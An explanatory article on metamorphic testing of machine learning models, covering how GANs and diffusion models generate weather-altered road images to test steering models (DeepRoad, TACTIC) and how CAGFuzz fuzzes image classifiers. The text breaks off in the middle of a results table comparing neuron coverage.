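# Testing machine learning systems with GAN-generated inputs and metamorphic relations

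## What is a metamorphic relation, and why is it used to test learned models?

Metamorphic testing tests software when nobody knows the correct output. A tester runs a program on one input, changes that input in a chosen way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as a correct program's outputs would be. The method dates from 1998 and began with ordinary programs. Researchers later applied it to machine learning models, and since 2018 some have used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to change the input. A GAN is a kind of neural network that can turn a photograph of a sunny road into a realistic picture of the same road in snow.

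### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of checking whether an output is correct. For a payroll program, it may be a worked example from the accounts department, and for an image classifier, it is usually a person who labels the picture. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues) defines the oracle problem as the situation in which no oracle exists or the existing one is too expensive to use. For example, a tester with image software can make a million new road images for a model that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle. None of the images comes with a correct angle, and paying people to supply them would cancel most of the benefit of generating the images.

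Learned models are especially hard to test because there is often no known correct answer to check their output against. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to their purpose, since people build them to answer questions that have no earlier answer. A written specification is not a practical substitute. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) observes that writing one for a driving model would mean recreating the logic of a human driver. Even an obviously wrong answer is weaker evidence of a bug than it would be in other software. Nobody expects an image classifier to be right every time, so one misclassified picture does not justify a bug report (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018, *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*).

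### Definition and general form

A metamorphic relation is a property that links the correct outputs for two or more related inputs. Because the property concerns how outputs compare, a tester can check it without knowing any single correct output. The original input is the source input, and the new one, which the tester makes from it by the transformation named in the relation, is the follow-up input. With one of each, many relations take the form

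$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)),$$

in the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, the first GAN-based metamorphic test of driving models. Here $p$ is the function that the program should compute, $i$ is the source input, $f_I$ is the change to the input, and $f_O$ is the matching change to the output. Changing the input and then running the program must give the same result as running the program and then changing the output.

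Suppose a program that computes the sine function returns 0.8415 for the sine of 1 (in radians). Few people could confirm that figure by sight. But $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$ for every $x$, so $f_I$ and $f_O$ both reverse the sign, and the tester can run the program on −1 and expect −0.8415. If the program returns −0.8402, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The tester has found a failure without looking up the sine of 1, but can't tell from the relation which output is wrong. A second relation is $\sin(x + 2\pi) = \sin(x)$, where $f_I$ adds $2\pi$ and $f_O$ leaves the output unchanged.

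Passing a metamorphic test is weaker evidence than failing one. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both sine relations. A program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the first but breaks the second, which is a good reason to use more than one relation.

The equation above is a special case. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allow a metamorphic relation to cover two or more inputs and their outputs, and allow the follow-up inputs to depend on the source output. This broader definition is useful for testing route-finding software, for example. If a program returns a shortest route from $x$ to $y$ that passes through $v$, then the shortest distance from $x$ to $v$ plus the shortest distance from $v$ to $y$ must equal the length of that route. This check takes three runs, and the tester needs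 the result of the first to set up the other two, because $v$ comes from it.

### Outputs that should stay the same, and outputs that should change

Some changes to an input should leave the output unchanged, and others should change it in a way the tester can predict. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) illustrates both with the standard deviation of a list of numbers. Shuffling the list or multiplying every number by −1 leaves the standard deviation unchanged, while multiplying every number by 2 doubles it.

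Some metamorphic relations for driving models require the output to stay nearly the same, and others require it to change in a predictable way. Changing the weather is the standard example of the first kind. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), one relation adds snow that hides part of the road but keeps the lane's direction and angle, and the output must stay within an error margin of the original. Mirroring the image is the standard example of the second kind. *MarMot* (2023), a system that monitors driving models while they run, uses both kinds. Dimming, higher contrast and slight blur should barely affect the steering angle, while a left-right flip should reverse its sign, so 10 degrees to the left becomes 10 degrees to the right.

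The relation to use depends on both the change to the input and the output being tested. Changing a scene from day to night should not alter the steering angle much, because the road keeps its shape, but it should alter the speed. A relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) therefore requires the car to slow down at night. *AutoMT* (2025), which uses a language model to convert traffic rules into relations, similarly requires the car to slow down when a red light is added at the roadside. These relations don't specify how much the speed should drop, so the test only checks that it is lower with the changed input than with the original.

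A tester who uses only the "stay the same" relations will miss a model that ignores its input. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* makes this point about arithmetic-style problems, where a model may reproduce a memorised answer even after someone has changed a condition on which the answer depends. The same thing can happen with steering. A model stuck at 5 degrees left would pass every weather relation ever devised, and a single mirrored image would expose it. (A model stuck at straight ahead would pass that one too, like the sine program that always returns 0.)

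### Why numerical outputs need a tolerance

Checking for equality is simple when the output is a class label but harder when it is a number, partly because computers round. Dwarakanath and colleagues test relations that hold exactly in theory, but they still accept scores that differ by up to $10^{-6}$ in absolute terms.

Steering angles raise a larger difficulty. Usually no single angle is the correct one, because a car can take the same bend safely at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off: a relation that demands identical angles will flag many harmless differences, and a very permissive one will let real errors through. Their compromise ties the tolerance to the model's ordinary error. Let $\hat\theta_i$ be the human driver's angle for source image $i$, and $\theta_{ti}$ the model's angle for the transformed image. The relation holds if

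$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, MSE_{orig},$$

where $MSE_{orig}$ is the model's mean squared error on the original images and $\lambda$ is a number that the tester chooses. Suppose the mean squared error is 9, which corresponds to a typical error of 3 degrees, and the tester sets $\lambda$ to 4. The model's angle on the foggy image may then differ from the human angle by up to 6 degrees.

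This version needs a human label for the source image but not for the follow-up. A simpler version compares the model's two outputs directly and flags the pair if they differ by more than a fixed bound $\epsilon$, so it needs no labels. In both versions the tester chooses the threshold, and a looser threshold can only reduce the number of failures, so a count of "inconsistent behaviours" means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

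### From ordinary programs to classifiers

Metamorphic testing began outside machine learning. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers wasted "successful" tests, meaning those that revealed no error, by usually ignoring them. Chen and colleagues proposed building further tests from the successful ones, aimed at errors common in the type of program being tested, and noted that the technique works without an oracle.

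One of their examples is a faulty program for solving simultaneous equations. The source input is

$$x + 2y + 3z = 1, \quad 2x + 2y + 3z = 1, \quad 3x + 3y + 3z = 1,$$

and the program returns $(0, 0, \tfrac{1}{3})$, which is correct. Swapping the second and third equations cannot change the solution. After the swap, however, the program reports that no solution exists, because a wrong starting value spoils the step that decides which equation to work on next. A tester who had substituted the first answer back into the equations would have found nothing amiss.

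A decade later, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing*, applied the idea to learning programs. Their properties covered general changes to the data, such as reordering it, adding a constant to every value or removing part of it. Xie and colleagues then wrote eleven relations specifically for classifiers and used them to test two algorithms in Weka, a widely used open-source machine learning package. The first, k-nearest neighbours, gives an item the most common label among the most similar training examples. The second, naive Bayes, computes the most probable label, assuming that the item's attributes are independent within each class. Each source input was a random training set plus one item to classify. To make a follow-up input, they might rename the classes or add an attribute that carried no information about them.

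Xie and colleagues also separated relations that a correct implementation must satisfy from relations that a user would merely expect. Weka's k-nearest-neighbours code broke only the second kind. When several labels tied, for instance, it took the first in the list, so renaming the classes could change the prediction. That may surprise a user, but the program has to break the tie somehow. The naive Bayes code broke relations that it had to satisfy, partly because it rounded continuous values too coarsely, and the team counted those violations as defects.

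Other researchers had already tested support vector machines that separate classes with a linear boundary. Dwarakanath and colleagues also tested the non-linear version and a deep image classifier. In one relation, the tester reorders the pixels of every training and test image in the same way, retrains the support vector machine, and expects the same classes with the same scores. The team proved that this relation holds. With a linear boundary, for example, the computation depends on the images only through sums of products of matching pixels, and reordering the terms does not change a sum. Across the two applications, the team's relations caught 71% of the bugs they had planted.

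All these relations test the code that does the learning. A program could satisfy every one of them and still produce a model that steers off a snowy road, if the training data contained no snow. Tian and colleagues tested trained models instead. They applied blur, fog, rain and other image changes to the inputs of three steering models from a public competition run by the education company Udacity, and checked whether the steering angles stayed within tolerance. A relation about sums can be proved, but no theorem guarantees that the right steering angle in fog is close to the right angle in sunshine. Testers believe it because of what people know about driving and because the added fog looks realistic. Most relations for GAN-generated inputs are justified empirically in this way.

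The approach has since spread beyond images. The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with large language models. A typical relation in these studies is that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change the sentiment the model assigns to it.

### How a GAN makes new inputs

Tian and colleagues produced their fog and rain with photo-editing filters. A GAN instead learns from examples what a kind of image looks like. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, which has two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent vector, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and estimates the probability that it came from the real data.

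Training alternates between the two. First the training program gives the discriminator a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts it so that its output rises on the real images and falls on the generated ones. Then the program holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator's output on generated images rises. It repeats the two steps many times. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. In symbols, the contest is

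$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random latent vectors in the second. The first term is largest when the discriminator outputs 1 on real images, and the second when it outputs 0 on generated ones. Training adjusts $D$ to increase the sum and $G$ to decrease it, though $G$ affects only the second term. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in the ideal case, this contest has one solution, in which the generated images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator, unable to tell them apart, outputs one half everywhere.

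That proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for convergence fail for actual networks. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the second term then gives the generator almost no signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start. They also warned that a generator can collapse, turning many different latent vectors into the same image. A tester who generated a million inputs might then have only a handful of distinct tests.

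The latent vector gives some control over the generator's output. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one latent vector to another, the generator produced a series of handwritten digits in which one numeral gradually became another. A small step can change an image's style, its content, or the shape of something in it, but the numbers in the vector are not labeled to show which.

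A GAN of this original type generates images from random numbers, so the images have no source input, which a metamorphic relation needs. Image-to-image translation starts from an existing image, which serves as the source input. In one common design, an additional network, the encoder, compresses a sunny photograph into a latent vector, and a generator trained on snowy photographs expands the vector into a snowy image. The aim is to change the weather without changing the road. The discriminator scores only how much the result resembles a real snowy photograph, so an image can score well even if the bend in the road has moved. Other terms in the training objective are meant to preserve the content.

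### Two meanings of "adversarial"

"Adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" means that the generator and the discriminator compete with each other. The model under test takes no part in that competition. For example, a GAN that generates images of snowy roads may never interact with a steering model during training.

An "adversarial test input" is one that someone has made or selected because the tested model is likely to get it wrong. This use of "adversarial" comes from a separate field, which Manning's *Adversarial examples*, a chapter in a book on GANs, describes as older than GANs. Lecture slides from the University of Washington trace it to work in 2004 on fooling spam filters, and then to the discovery in 2013 that imperceptible changes to an image can make a classifier fail.

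An ordinary snowy image from a GAN is thus adversarial only in the sense that its generator was trained against a second network. It becomes an adversarial test input if a tester finds it by searching many such images, or the latent vectors behind them, for ones that make the steering model fail. The most familiar adversarial inputs don't involve a GAN. They come from gradient-based perturbations, which are changes to the raw input, usually below a fixed size, computed from the tested model's gradients. These gradients measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each input value.

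## How does a GAN turn a sunny road image into a test?

DeepRoad, a GAN-based system by Zhang and colleagues, converts sunny highway footage into snowy or rainy footage. It then runs a driving model on both versions and counts the frames where the two steering angles differ. Whether a difference indicates a fault in the model depends heavily on the quality of the converted image.

### Why DeepRoad replaced DeepTest's filters

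DeepTest, the earlier system by Tian and colleagues, made its fog and rain with image filters. Zhang and colleagues objected that the results looked unrealistic. The fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with a smoke pattern, and it did not get denser with distance as real fog does. The rain was a set of lines on top of the picture, without the blur that real rain causes when it wets the windscreen or camera. DeepTest also shifted and rotated images, which left borders that a car's camera would rarely record. The filters could not produce snow, which changes the texture of the road and trees in ways that a simple rule can't reproduce.

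If a model steers badly on an image that a real camera wouldn't produce, the tester can't tell whether the model or the test is at fault.

People who later compared the images agreed that the filters were unconvincing. In *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) showed 34 students and industry practitioners pairs of road images, one real and one synthetic. Participants judged the real image more realistic than DeepTest's 94% of the time. With DeepRoad's images, they could not tell the two apart in 41% of cases. The study used only 20 images from each method, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is very large.

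In 2026, generators still produce more realistic road images than filters do, though the generators are no longer GANs. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) applied two filter libraries and four generative image editors to the same 40 clear-day road images. Three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, then accepted or rejected each result. They accepted the best editor's images about 3.6 times as often as the best library's. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and night remained difficult. No people checked these decisions, and the three models also rejected some genuine bad-weather photographs.

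### How UNIT translates an image

DeepRoad makes snowy and rainy versions of road images with UNIT, an image-to-image translation network that other researchers published in 2017. UNIT learns from two collections of photographs, such as one sunny and one snowy. The two collections don't have to show the same roads.

The design assumes that a sunny and a snowy photograph of the same scene have the same latent vector. If so, the vector describes the scene without the weather, and the weather depends on which generator turns the vector back into an image.

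UNIT has six networks, three for each kind of weather. The encoder $E_1$ compresses sunny images into latent vectors, and $E_2$ does the same for snowy ones, both into one shared latent space. The generator $G_1$ expands a latent vector into a sunny image, and $G_2$ expands it into a snowy one. The discriminators $D_1$ and $D_2$ estimate whether an image is a real example of its kind. After training, translating a sunny image $x$ takes only two of the six:

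$$\tau(x) = G_2(E_1(x)).$$

Training combines three kinds of loss, where a loss is a number that training tries to make small.

The *reconstruction loss* applies within one kind of weather. Encoding a sunny image $x_1$ and expanding it again as sunny should give an image $G_1(E_1(x_1))$ close to the original. This forces the latent vector to keep enough detail to redraw the scene. Zhang and colleagues call this the VAE loss, after the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it.

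The *GAN loss* is the contest from the previous section, run once for each kind of weather. It trains $G_2$ to produce images that $D_2$ cannot distinguish from real snowy photographs.

The *cycle-consistency loss* covers a round trip. A sunny image that UNIT translates into snow and back again should return unchanged:

$$G_1(E_2(G_2(E_1(x_1)))) \approx x_1.$$

A matching condition applies to snowy images translated to sunny and back. If the snowy version of a sunny image lost a bend in the road, the generator would have no information for redrawing it when translating back. UNIT trains the encoders and generators to minimise the sum of all these losses, while the discriminators are trained to maximise the GAN losses.

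None of the losses directly compares the road in the snowy image with the road in the sunny one. In principle, a version of UNIT could mirror every image when converting it to snow and mirror it again when converting it back. This would recover the original image, and the mirrored snowy roads would still look like snowy roads, but every left-hand bend would become a right-hand bend in the snowy image. DeepRoad had no failure this drastic. Zhang and colleagues inspected its images and found that they kept the main features, such as the shapes of trees and roads. They also admit that they had no good standard for measuring image quality, and that a GAN may drop trees or cars from a scene, which could threaten the validity of the test.

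### The relation and the count

DeepRoad's metamorphic relation is that the steering angle should not depend on the weather. For a driving model $DNN$, every frame $i$ in the footage $I$, and every weather change $\tau$,

$$DNN(\tau(i)) = DNN(i).$$

Whether the right angle on snow really is the same as on a dry road is open to argument. Even if it is, steering angles need a tolerance, so Zhang and colleagues set a fixed error bound $\epsilon$ and count the frames that exceed it:

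$$IB(DNN, I) = \sum_{i \in I} f\big(|DNN(i) - DNN(\tau(i))| > \epsilon\big),$$

where $f$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. $IB$ stands for "inconsistent behaviours".

Suppose a model outputs 3 degrees left on a sunny frame and 16 degrees left on the snowy version (both angles are invented). The 13-degree difference counts as inconsistent at a bound of 10 degrees but not at 20. If the human driver had steered 15 degrees left at that point, the model's mistake would be on the sunny original, and its output on the snowy version would be nearly right. DeepRoad would still count the frame as one inconsistency, in the snow column.

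### What DeepRoad found

The sunny footage came from two highway episodes in Udacity's public driving data, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube, skipping near-identical neighbouring frames and removing by hand the rainy frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen. Each set came from a single video, so the "snow" in these results is close to one particular snowfall. According to the reference list of an earlier version of the DeepRoad paper, the snow video showed a morning drive in Greenville, North Carolina, and the rain video was an hour-long relaxation video of rain on a car roof.

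The team tested three models from the Udacity competition, named Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman, at bounds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. These are the counts at the two ends of that range:

| Weather | Model | Frames differing by more than 10° | Frames differing by more than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 14 |
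| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 0 |

These counts can't reliably be turned into percentages, because Zhang and colleagues do not state which episode each count covers. Autumn's snow count is about twice the length of the shorter episode, so it must include frames from the longer one. Its rain count could be 94% of the shorter episode, 35% of the longer or 25% of both together. For the same reason, the table can't show that snow was harder than rain. Comparing models within one kind of weather is safer, if all three ran on the same frames.

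On that comparison, Rwightman was by far the steadiest, although Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above it in Udacity's competition. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepRoad can measure robustness that the original test data does not reveal. That seems fair, though a model's steady answers may still be wrong.

Autumn's rain result is strange. The count is 5,279 at every bound, so every flagged frame was off by more than 40 degrees and none was off by between 10 and 40. This looks more like a breakdown than a modest loss of accuracy in rain, which would presumably produce some medium-sized errors too.

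Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it does not use earlier frames. But by their own description, Autumn starts by computing optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the picture from one frame to the next. UNIT translated the frames one at a time, and none of its losses required the rain to look consistent between frames. The translated texture may therefore have flickered, and optical flow would have registered the flicker as motion. The DeepRoad experiments do not test this inference, but if it is right, a large part of Autumn's count reflects the way the test was made. Running Autumn on real footage of a rainy drive would help settle this, since real rain also moves between frames.

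### Searching for the weather that breaks a model

UNIT turns each sunny frame into one fixed snowy frame. Real snowy scenes vary in snow depth, light and cloud, and a model might work in most of these conditions but fail in a few. Li and colleagues built a system called TACTIC to find the conditions in which the model fails.

TACTIC replaces UNIT with a related network, MUNIT, which splits the description of an image in two. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, whose own system uses a GAN to make simulator images look real, explain the split for road scenes. A content code holds the road layout, lane positions, vehicles and signs, and a style code holds things like the weather and the time of day. To translate a sunny image $x_1$, MUNIT extracts its content $c_1$ and combines it with a style $s_2$ from the rainy collection:

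$$(c_1, s_1) = E_1(x_1), \qquad x_2 = G_2(c_1, s_2).$$

Changing the style vector $s_2$ produces the same road in different rain. Using one $s_2$ for a whole set of frames gives them all the same rain, so a tester can treat a style vector as a weather condition and check how a model performs in it.

TACTIC starts its search from a random style vector, makes a changed copy, and applies both to the sunny frames. It keeps whichever vector scores higher and repeats until 100 attempts in a row have brought no improvement. Li and colleagues ran the search until they had four vectors for each kind of weather. Finding one took about 15 hours.

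The score has two parts, which the team weighted equally. One is the average change in steering angle,

$$F_d(s) = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{x \in I} |f(x) - f(g(x, s))|,$$

where $f$ is the driving model and $g(x, s)$ is frame $x$ in style $s$. TACTIC rescales this to lie between 0 and 1. The other part rewards variety, so that the search does not keep finding the same error. It measures how much the style adds to a form of neuron coverage. In the version behind the main results, that means driving neurons above or below the range of values they took on the training data.

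Li and colleagues tested three driving models in five conditions. For the Dave-orig model, they compared TACTIC's four styles with four random styles on Udacity's 5,614 test frames, which gives 22,456 translated scenes for each method and condition. The counts below are averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Over 10°, TACTIC | Over 10°, random styles | Over 40°, TACTIC | Over 40°, random styles |
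|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 18,675 | 2,971 | 4,304 | 2 |
| Sunshine | 2,630 | 1,301 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | 9,795 | 1,485 | 688 | 0 |
| Snow by day | 13,451 | 3,605 | 210 | 1 |
| Snow at night | 20,879 | 7,323 | 12,075 | 73 |

In rain, 44% of TACTIC's scenes moved the steering by more than 10 degrees, compared with 7% for random styles. Random night-time snow almost never shifted the angle by more than 40 degrees, but TACTIC's worst night-time snow did so in over half of the scenes. Part of the difference comes from TACTIC's step-by-step search. When style vectors were drawn at random but scored the same way, the number of rainy scenes with steering changes over 10 degrees fell from 9,795 to 3,634.

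The team also retrained DeepRoad's translator on the same YouTube data and compared it with TACTIC one style at a time, so each count is out of 5,614 frames. In rain, with a 10-degree threshold, TACTIC flagged 3,036 frames and DeepRoad flagged 487.

The sunshine results in that comparison deserve more attention than Li and colleagues give them. Udacity's test frames were already sunny, so translating them into sunshine should have little effect. DeepRoad still flagged 355 frames at 10 degrees, not far below its 487 for rain. At 20 degrees it flagged 40 frames in sunshine and only 20 in rain. The control is imperfect because the sunny YouTube video showed different roads and light, but it suggests that some of the failures in the rain column come from the translation itself rather than the rain.

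TACTIC's search has a related weakness. Its score rises when the steering angle changes, but doesn't measure whether the road stayed where it was. A style vector that smudges the lane markings or bends the road would score well for the wrong reason. To prevent this, the team relies on MUNIT's content code and on the realism survey, in which TACTIC's images did about as well as DeepRoad's (participants could not tell them from real ones in 44% of pairs). But the survey can't establish that the road is unchanged, because an image can look real and still show a different bend.

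### Diffusion models take over the editing

Most newer driving tests use images made by diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise, or a noisy copy of an existing image, and removes the noise in steps until a clean picture remains, usually guided by a text prompt. These models are convenient because the tester can download one ready-made and type "change season to autumn" instead of collecting a thousand frames of every season and training an image translator.

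*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies such edits inside a driving simulator. The driving model receives the edited camera image and chooses a steering command, the simulator moves the car, and the process repeats with the next image. The test fails if the car leaves its lane or hits something. This avoids the arbitrary bound on steering angles, but the edited road must still match the simulated one, or the model will steer for a road that differs from the one the car is on.

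The team compared three ways of editing:

- *Instruction-editing* changes the whole image according to a text command.
- *Inpainting* leaves the road's pixels untouched and repaints everything else. The simulator supplies the exact outline of the road.
- *Inpainting with refinement* then reworks the whole inpainted image so that road and surroundings fit together, using a map of the original's edges as a guide.

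Diffusion was too slow for this, at roughly 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could look drastically different. So the team trained CycleGANs, which use the same round-trip idea as UNIT, to imitate the diffusion models' edits. The CycleGANs took about 12 milliseconds per image and produced steadier video.

Across 108 simulated drives with four lane-keeping models, Baresi and colleagues recorded 600 failures, compared with 31 from the simulator's own weather and lighting settings. But 411 of the 600 came from instruction-editing, whose images human raters found the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the models, and add that these images were also the furthest from the training data. The other 189 failures came from the two inpainting methods and are probably better evidence of real weaknesses. In a second simulator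 with city traffic, a more capable system called InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles under edited conditions, but did neither in the unedited version.

*AutoMT* applies diffusion to recorded footage from Germany and California. One model adds objects such as a pedestrian or a traffic light inside a marked region, and another changes the weather of the whole scene. To avoid flicker, the system edits a single image, then uses a video model to generate the following frames from that image and the car's speed and steering. This solves the problem that may have affected Autumn, but it requires generating the whole clip. Some viewers found the results blurry and unnaturally smooth.

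*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* compares DeepRoad with a method that adds snow using the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL. The comparison treats broken relations as warnings of a coming crash in a simulator. The diffusion method's warnings caught 141 of 196 crashes, and DeepRoad's caught 44. The diffusion method's reported advantage in precision (the share of warnings that preceded a crash), 66% against 15%, is much less certain, because it was tested on only 480 crash-free cases and DeepRoad on 3,901. The diffusion method raised a false warning in 15% of its crash-free cases, compared with 6% for DeepRoad. At its 15% rate, 3,901 crash-free cases would have produced about 585 false warnings and cut its precision to roughly 19%.

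### Checking that the road survived

DeepRoad relied on visual inspection to check its images. Some newer systems include an automatic check, and Baresi and colleagues document theirs most carefully. Their system uses a separate network to mark the road pixels in the original and edited images. It then scores how well the two road shapes agree, from 0 to 1, and discards the edit if the score is below 0.9. The check rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the refined ones and under 1% of the inpainted ones, as expected from how much freedom each method has to alter the road.

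The team also compared the check with human judgment. Participants looked at 108 pairs of images, half of which had passed the check, and said whether the road had the same shape and direction. At least two thirds of them agreed on 87 pairs. The check had accepted 51 of these, and people saw a changed road in 3. It had rejected the other 36, and people thought 16 were fine. Baresi and colleagues report the wrongly accepted pairs as 3% of all 87, but the check missed 13% of the 23 pairs in which people saw a changed road. That is still a good result, and most of the check's errors are the safer kind, since wrongly rejecting an image only wastes time.

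However, this check was never used on snow or rain. The team left both out because slippery roads can change the correct way to drive. DeepRoad and TACTIC were most concerned with those conditions, which are also harder to check, as *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Its system translates driving videos between clear and bad weather, and its training rewards overlap between the lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in the original and in the output. The paper warns that comparing clear with bad weather is unreliable because bad weather hides things. If snow covers a lane marking, the score drops even though the edit is correct. The team therefore computes the reward while the model runs without a weather prompt, when it tends to leave the weather alone. That trains the model to preserve the scene in general, but it doesn't confirm that any particular snowy video has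 the right road.

*AutoMT* checks the road more loosely. A language model that accepts images compares only the type of road before and after the edit, for example whether it is still an intersection, so a test in which a bend had moved would still pass. About 98% of the tests pass this check. Only about half pass another check, for whether the requested change is visible at all. Once all the checks are combined, 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones are usable.

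Even usable tests give unreliable results. Fifteen licensed drivers reviewed 118 of them and agreed with the test results in 66% of cases. They considered the car's behaviour reasonable in about a third of the tests flagged as violations. In one of these, the scene had turned snowy and the car kept its speed, which the drivers thought safe enough. The drivers are a rough standard, though, because they did not agree with each other very well.

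*HorizonWeaver* and *HorizonComposer* are general editors for driving scenes, and their quality checks concern smaller details. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) uses a vision-language model to flag distorted geometry and inconsistent lighting. When an edit removes an object, the edited image must also pass an edge comparison with the original. *HorizonComposer* (2026) gives an example in which a rival editor erased the words "BUS ONLY" from the road surface. A check on the road's outline would probably have passed that image, because the road's shape had not changed. The loss may not matter in a test of steering angles, but a car that has to choose a lane needs those words.

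## How are GANs steered toward inputs that make a model fail?

DeepRoad found only the failures that its snowy images happened to cause, whereas TACTIC searched for the weather that changed the steering most. People who test image classifiers have added similar searches by selecting from finished images, searching inside the generator, or training the generator against the tested model.

Most of these tools depend on the same metamorphic relation, though few of the papers describe it as one: the altered image still shows the same kind of object, so the classifier should give it the same label. The search can produce images that break this relation. For example, a tool looking for images of a 3 that a classifier labels as an 8 may generate an actual 8, in which case the classifier is correct.

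### Keeping the images that activate more neurons

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for failures. In coverage-guided fuzzing, an altered input that makes the program run new code goes back into the pool to be altered again. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) adapts this to image classifiers. It alters images with a GAN and measures coverage in neurons instead of lines of code.

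The GAN is a CycleGAN, which normally translates between two different kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings. Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione instead split a single dataset into halves, A and B, that contain the same kinds of image. One generator, $P$, learns to turn images from A into images that could belong to B, and another, $Q$, learns the reverse. The test image is the result of a round trip:

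$$x' = Q(P(x)).$$

Cycle-consistency training brings $x'$ close to $x$ but not identical to it, and the small errors that remain are the alteration. DeepRoad instead used the intermediate image, before it is translated back, and needed the reverse translation only for training.

CAGFuzz then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an image from a pool, favouring recent additions.
2. It generates several altered versions of that image.
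3. It compares each version with the original, using an existing image-recognition network called VGG-19. VGG-19 turns each image into a list of 4,096 numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists, $X \cdot Y / (\|X\| \, \|Y\|)$, is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. CAGFuzz requires a similarity above 0.9 and keeps the five closest versions.
4. It runs the tested model on those five. A version joins the pool if it activates more neurons than the original did.

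In the paper's example, the tested model has 100 neurons. The original image activates 32 of them and the altered image activates 35, so the altered image joins the pool. But this test compares only the two images. Earlier images may already have activated all 35 neurons, in which case the altered image adds nothing to the pool's total coverage. An altered image that activated only 30 neurons would not join the pool, even if ten of them had never been active before.

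CAGFuzz relies on $x'$ having the same correct label as $x$. Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione use this as a metamorphic relation, though they do not call it one. They start from images that the classifier gets right and count every wrong answer on an altered version as an error, because they take the VGG-19 check to show that the alteration preserved the meaning. The error count therefore depends heavily on that check. VGG-19 is also one of the models they test, so the check may share the blind spots it is supposed to expose. The paper does not report how often images of two different digits score above 0.9, which would help in judging the check.

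### Does activating more neurons reveal more faults?

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above a threshold. The idea comes from code coverage. A test can't reveal a bug in a line of code that never runs, and by analogy, it can't reveal a fault in a neuron that never activates. The analogy is loose, because a neuron may not have the kind of identifiable purpose that a line of code usually has. A network can also make a mistake using only neurons that the tests have activated many times.

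CAGFuzz raises coverage. Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione tested nine combinations of model and dataset, and CAGFuzz reached the highest coverage in six. The largest gain was for VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG-19, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where coverage rose from 51% with the training images to 62% with the generated ones. Other gains were much smaller. On the large ImageNet collection, coverage of the same type of network rose from 13.3% to 14.5%.

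The paper's results for handwritten digits show how far coverage and errors can come apart. The table compares CAGFuzz with two earlier tools on three small networks. DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, and DeepHunter applies ordinary changes such as blur and rotation. (DeepHunter's code was not public, so the team wrote its own version of those changes.)

| Images | LeNet-1 coverage | LeNet-4 coverage | LeNet-5 coverage | Errors from 2,000 altered digits |
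|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 38.5% | 72.4% | 86.4% | – |
| DeepXplore | 57.7% | 81.9% | 87.3% | 34 |
| DeepHunter | 53.8% | 80.2% | 89.0% | 670 |
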